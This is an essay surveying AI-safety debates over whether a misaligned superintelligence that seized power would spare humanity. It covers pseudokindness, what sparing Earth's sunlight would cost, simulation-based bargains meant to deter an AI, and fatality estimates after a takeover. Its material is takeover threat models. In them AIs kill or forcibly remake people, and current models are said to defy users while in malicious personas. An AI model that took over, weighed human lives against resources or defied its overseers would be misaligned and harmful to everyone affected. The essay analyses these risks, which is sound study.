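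Carlsmith makes a similar point about extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky would base on all living humans and no AIs. If we already share the world with intelligent AIs whose interests matter morally, Carlsmith thinks they should plausibly have a say too. Having different values can't be grounds for excluding them, because it would also exclude many humans. He is even open to tolerating AIs that aren't sentient, partly because he doubts that so much moral importance should rest on our current concept of consciousness.

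Carlsmith accepts that a liberal society needs hard power against those who would destroy it, so he and MIRI could agree about the Ant Queen. They might still disagree about whether a peaceful paperclip maker should be allowed to become powerful.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, gives two reasons to doubt that superintelligence would almost certainly destroy us. First, it might *be* humanity, or much of what is worth preserving in it, as "our worthy descendants", though he doesn't develop this idea. Second, people could design a superintelligence to doubt its own judgment, avoid disruption and seek others' approval before acting. Such an AI could want very different things from us without forcing them on anyone. But someone would have to build in the humility, which, like cosmopolitan values, wouldn't arise by default. Schwitzgebel also imagines a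 superintelligence that regards humans as a nature lover regards wild animals. One reader replied that such an AI might feel free to experiment on us or manage us.

All these writers think nonhuman minds could matter a great deal. The commenter who accepted the label human-centric carbon chauvinist starts from human interests instead. Someone with that view could reject a successor however rich its inner life. The reversed-places argument has little force for someone who feels no duty of fairness toward AIs.

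## Would a misaligned AI care about humans enough to spare them?

An AI could lack cosmopolitan values, waste every galaxy it reached and still leave the people now alive in peace. Many people would care more about being spared than about the galaxies. In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. His critics mostly agree, since an indifferent AI with unchecked power would probably expand its industry until it boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials, killing humans as a side effect. But they doubt that the AI would be *completely* indifferent.

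Christiano made this case in the comments on Soares's essay. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) later reprinted much of the exchange because its compiler thought the question was still unresolved. Christiano agreed with the claim in the essay's title but objected to Soares and Yudkowsky's near-certainty that death would follow an AI takeover. He thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions. He still thought people should try hard to avoid one, since it would be irreversible and probably a mistake even if far fewer people died.

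### A millionth or a trillionth

Christiano's argument is about a narrow trait that he calls kindness. Soares renamed it pseudokindness because he thought the ordinary word had too many other connotations. An agent has the trait to the extent that it devotes resources to what existing weak agents want. Replacing cows with prettier cows wouldn't count, because the agent has to help the existing cows get what they want.

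People kill cows when they gain something by it, but not for arbitrarily small gains. Christiano is confident that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on satisfying the wishes of weak agents. He doesn't measure this, but a millionth of the world economy is only a little over a hundred million dollars a year. People spend far more than that on protecting wildlife, though partly for their own benefit.

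Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would use less than a trillionth of its resources for kindness. He objected that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, are over a million times kinder than that. He also argued that a mind with many loosely connected desires has many chances for one of them to be kind. Evolution and training would do little to remove such a small desire, because it would be almost no disadvantage.

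Christiano expected some people to object that nobody knows how to align an AI. He replied that evolution wasn't trying to make humans kind either. He also expected the objection that humans single out kindness because they happen to have it, and that every species might think its own quirks are common. Christiano agreed that this would be a fair objection if the question were about art, which humans ask about only because they like it. But any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will kill it, so humans didn't choose that question to suit themselves.

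Kindness to strangers might also be a misfiring of care for relatives, or a side effect of encoding a brain's design in a small genome. Christiano answered that AI training is also imperfect and rewards AIs for pleasing people, which could misfire in the same way. Humans can also tell relatives from strangers and the strong from the weak, yet they care a little about all of them.

### The accidents that made humans kind

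Yudkowsky has a longer explanation of human kindness, which Christiano summarized as a list of about ten accidents. Early humans had to trade favors but weren't clever enough to track favors and kinship exactly. They usually lived among allies, and they understood other people by empathizing with them. Religion and belief in objective morality came later, for reasons that could have been different. On Christiano's reading, Yudkowsky gives evolved aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AIs almost none.

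Christiano thought the list supported the opposite conclusion. A single accident might well have made humans unusually kind, but if ten small ones each contributed, other minds would probably have their own mix of contributing factors, and total kindness would vary less between kinds of mind. He listed reasons AIs might be kind: training rewards kindness to humans, they learn by imitating humans who are known to be kind, and everyone around them expects them to appear kind. He could accept a probability of 50% or somewhat lower, but said that "~0% seems like a joke".

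The averaging argument depends on the accidents being fairly independent and on AIs having enough of their own. It also leaves out a difference between evolution and AI training that Christiano found compelling. Evolution shaped human desires while our ancestors were quite stupid, and hasn't had time to remove the kindness since. Developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so training could remove its kindness. He thought this would happen only if kindness were a real handicap in training. One commenter came away putting the chance of kind aliens somewhat above 5%, but still gave a 90% chance that the first superintelligence would have no kindness.

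### Kind in what way?

Soares conceded that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on their preferences "in precisely the right way". But he thought there were many ways to satisfy someone's preferences and that most would go badly. For example, an AI might grant every wish within a budget, so that only the most careful people stayed alive and well. To satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares would want an AI to work from people's extrapolated volition, but he saw no reason to expect that of one with some stray impulse to help.

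Soares also doubted that humans are pseudokind, which would undermine Christiano's only example. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but he would rather spend the money helping the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would do much the same, teaching it friendship instead of granting its wishes. Humans who care about weaker creatures also have ideas about what those creatures should become, and an AI that cared about humans would have its own ideas about what humans should become.

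Christiano replied that ordinary people who want to help someone ask first, and try something else if the person hates the plan. He thought some utilitarians might "help" others in a way that the recipients would find as bad as murder, but he considered that unusual. He imagined a weak species wondering if humans would kill them all when they arrived, and argued that the humans wouldn't need a full theory of what those creatures would want on reflection in order to let them live.

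Soares had in mind a slower failure, in which the creatures might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, much as teenagers with enough power might commit forever to a foolish philosophy. Another commenter asked why people who feared doing such harm wouldn't leave the aliens alone. Vladimir Nesov, also commenting, described nonintervention as the first approximation to pseudokindness, which would mean giving the weak agents some resources and letting them run their own affairs. This is the best answer to Soares's examples, nearly all of which involve an AI that meddles. But nonintervention wouldn't protect people from one another, and an AI would need a reason to leave them alone rather than improve them.

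By the end, Soares had changed his view slightly. He wrote that caring about existing agents might be a common way for arbitrary drives to turn out, and he gave that argument enough weight to support a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. It made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, though he was unsure what he would conclude. He also considered adding a footnote to his predictions of death, since an AI might store people's brain states and run them later. Yudkowsky said he sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI will store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

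### Would kindness survive reflection?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the trait would last even if an AI started with it. He compared it to concern for the gods. A premodern person might be shocked that later civilizations do nothing for the spirits that make plants grow, but those civilizations stopped because they no longer believe the spirits are real, not because they became cruel. An AI that thought much harder than we can might likewise decide that "weak", "existing" and "preference" are confused ideas. It might see no reason to favor minds that happen to exist now over better ones it could create, or it might direct its care toward an idealized human that none of us resembles.

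Christiano pointed out that this was also a prediction about what humans would do after long reflection, and he didn't believe they would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found it implausible that most people would, on reflection, end the lives of others who wanted to live. Another commenter argued that an AI with some kindness would foresee a horrifying result and avoid it. Habryka answered that the result would horrify us but not the AI. Habryka's argument gives a reason for doubt, but it doesn't establish which way an AI's concepts would change, and he described the process as chaotic.

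One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have some cruelty, and enjoy watching its enemies suffer or wielding power over others. The commenter thought a quick death might be preferable to the combined effect of such desires. The same commenter worried that readers would take Christiano to mean a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a small utopia, odds that people who expect to die of old age might like. Christiano replied that his 50% for death already included AIs with spiteful or otherwise hostile preferences. He thought training favors spite much less than evolution did, because an AI gains nothing from it. The commenter suggested that spite might still arise from training AIs to compete with one another or from trying to teach them a sense of justice.

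### What sparing Earth would cost

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky calculated how much of the Sun's light an AI would give up by leaving Earth its share. With Earth's radius *R* at 6.4 × 10⁶ meters and its distance from the Sun *d* at 1.5 × 10¹¹ meters, the fraction is

πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output. An AI that controlled only the Sun and devoted a trillionth of its output to kindness would leave Earth frozen. But if the AI controlled more than about 450 stars like the Sun, a trillionth of their combined output would be enough to supply Earth's sunlight.

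An expanding AI would lose more by waiting. To keep Earth habitable, it would have to build its first industry more slowly or somewhere else, such as the Moon or Mercury. A commenter estimated the delay at a month, and Christiano thought that was roughly right. Matolcsi, whose 2024 post on bargaining with AIs is discussed below, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. The loss from a month's delay would therefore be one part in 60 billion. Matolcsi thinks the loss from a year's delay might be as much as one part in 100 million if alien civilizations were expanding toward us.

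| What the AI gives up | Share of its resources | If it spends a trillionth | If it spends a billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, if it has only the Sun | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 450 times too little | Enough twice over |
| Earth's sunlight, if it has 100 billion such stars | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ | Enough 200 million times over | Enough 200 billion times over |
| A month's delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 17 times too little | Enough 60 times over |
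| A month's delay, with aliens expanding toward us | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 800 times too little | Barely enough |

Even without aliens, an AI willing to give up only a trillionth of its resources would accept less than two days of delay. Christiano therefore thought that at a trillionth it mattered whether the AI would merely store people's brain states, while at a billionth he didn't think anyone had to die. Storing people would use up far less of the AI's resources than waiting for them. These calculations assume a patient AI, since a month's delay would matter much more to one that cared much more about this year than the next.

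### Why cheap isn't enough

Yudkowsky used the sunlight figure to argue against the idea that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it; he would have to want to. Yudkowsky meant the comparison only to refute the argument from size, not to show whether an AI would want to help. An AI content with a few gigawatts would also leave Earth its light, but he expects developers to treat such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one.

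Even an AI that wanted to help humans might not accept the delay needed to spare them. A month's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the universe, but by Ord's figures that is about a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars. A commenter on a later post by Greenblatt compared this to shopping for fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with humans to one without them and still prefer the extra stars.

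Greenblatt replied that he meant a different sort of caring, in which an agent sets aside a small share of its resources for something, however rich the agent turns out to be. He noted that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Humans care in both ways, so the human example doesn't show which kind of caring an AI would have. Christiano's figures for kindness are shares of resources, so he is assuming the kind that Greenblatt describes.

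Yudkowsky and Soares return to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They suppose that an AI has millions or billions of preferences, including a preference that free people get what they want, and that it devotes a billionth of the universe to satisfying that preference. They expect the AI's other preferences to distort how it does so. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

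Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of such caring going wrong. The AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them. It might move everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone, and the first to master the system would then rule it until the stars died out. This last example addresses the hope for nonintervention, though people left alone on Earth run a similar risk today. They call these illustrations, not predictions, and expect that an AI would never come to care about humans in this way. The examples show that such caring could go wrong in many ways, but they don't establish how often it would if an AI cared a little.

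### Bargaining for survival

An AI without any kindness might still spare humans if it gained something by doing so, but their labor probably wouldn't be enough. The law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky objects that the law assumes both parties continue to exist. When cars arrived, horses could still work, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay. Humans would similarly have to produce more with Earth's sunlight than the AI could.

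*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of the supplement, argues that a promise from the AI would be no safer, because a superintelligence would have no human sense of honor and nobody could punish it for breaking its word. People could instead pay AIs before they become strong enough to rebel, but Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that this could be astronomically expensive if an AI values each extra unit of resources as much as the last.

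David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposed a bargain that other civilizations would enforce. Suppose some human-like civilizations align their AIs and go on to control much of the universe. They could run many simulations of societies about to build superintelligence, realistic enough to fool a young AI. Whenever a misaligned AI took over in a simulation and bound itself never to harm the humans on its Earth, the civilization running the simulation would reward it with ten real planets. An AI that took over our world couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations.

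Suppose an AI wants only paperclips and thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is *p*. If it spares humans, it gives up one planet in a real world and gains ten in a simulated one, so it should spare them when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 9%. If the delay from sparing Earth would make the AI lose more than one planet's worth of resources, the simulators can offer more.

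Soares had already objected to a similar idea. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches, and humans in the branches where alignment succeeds might trade resources for the survival of those in the branches where it fails. Soares argued that 20% confidence in success doesn't imply that 20% of branches succeed, because the outcome may already be nearly fixed. If success required 75 lucky coin flips, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would have survivors, and everything they owned would hardly buy a single star. Matolcsi answered that the resources could come from any civilization enough like ours, not just branches that split off today, including one that diverged 200 years ago and managed things better.

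Other commenters raised different objections. A victorious AI could run its own simulations to reward young AIs for ignoring humans, and if AIs usually win, they would have far more resources for this than humans would. Future people might also decline to keep a promise that Matolcsi made while afraid for his friends, just as an adult ignores a childhood vow to spend everything on comic books. And buyers who valued humans as curiosities might be satisfied with a frozen copy. Matolcsi himself says that the bargain wouldn't stop an AI from using weapons of mass destruction if they helped it take over faster. His proposal gives a calculating AI a reason for restraint, but a weak one if the AI doubts that anyone would reward it.

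### Estimates of the dead

Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, made a forecast that accounts for kindness, trade and violence. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at 25%. He counts as dead anyone an AI turns into a very different person without their consent, so the warped humans Soares describes would mostly count as deaths.

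Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs will have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive won't be enough, for instance because rival AIs are racing one another. After some adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people at 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. A desire to kill or remake people adds a 4% chance of extinction. The takeover itself adds a 5% chance of extinction and, if industry doesn't wipe people out, kills about a quarter of them on average. A small motive does little to prevent deaths from the takeover, because violence might make the takeover more likely to succeed.

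In a later comment, he estimated the motives separately. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would motivate them to do so, if the AIs take such trade seriously and nobody offers more for something else. By his figures, AIs probably won't be kind enough to spare humans for that reason alone, so much of his optimism depends on trade. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills most people to about 35%.

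One reader of the post put the chance that training would produce such caring at only 1%. Alignment would have to go largely right for an AI to care about people themselves rather than some easily made imitation of them, and in that case the AI probably wouldn't have taken over. This argument is a good reason to be more pessimistic about AIs that seize power than about AIs in general. It is weaker against Christiano's view that a trace of kindness could arise without any success at alignment.

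John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects that either few people would die or nearly everyone would. He argues that people would resist if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, so an AI that didn't care about killing billions would probably kill the rest too, to remove the threat. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers.

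Levin puts 29% on extinction or a few survivors kept as if in a zoo, 8% on an AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% on fewer deaths than that. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. These numbers are consistent only if nearly all of the 63% is futures without a takeover, so Levin gives little probability to the case Christiano had in mind, in which an AI takes control and lets people live. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate how many galaxies it stood to lose. Current models often defy people when they lapse into something like a delusional or malicious persona, and an AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself.
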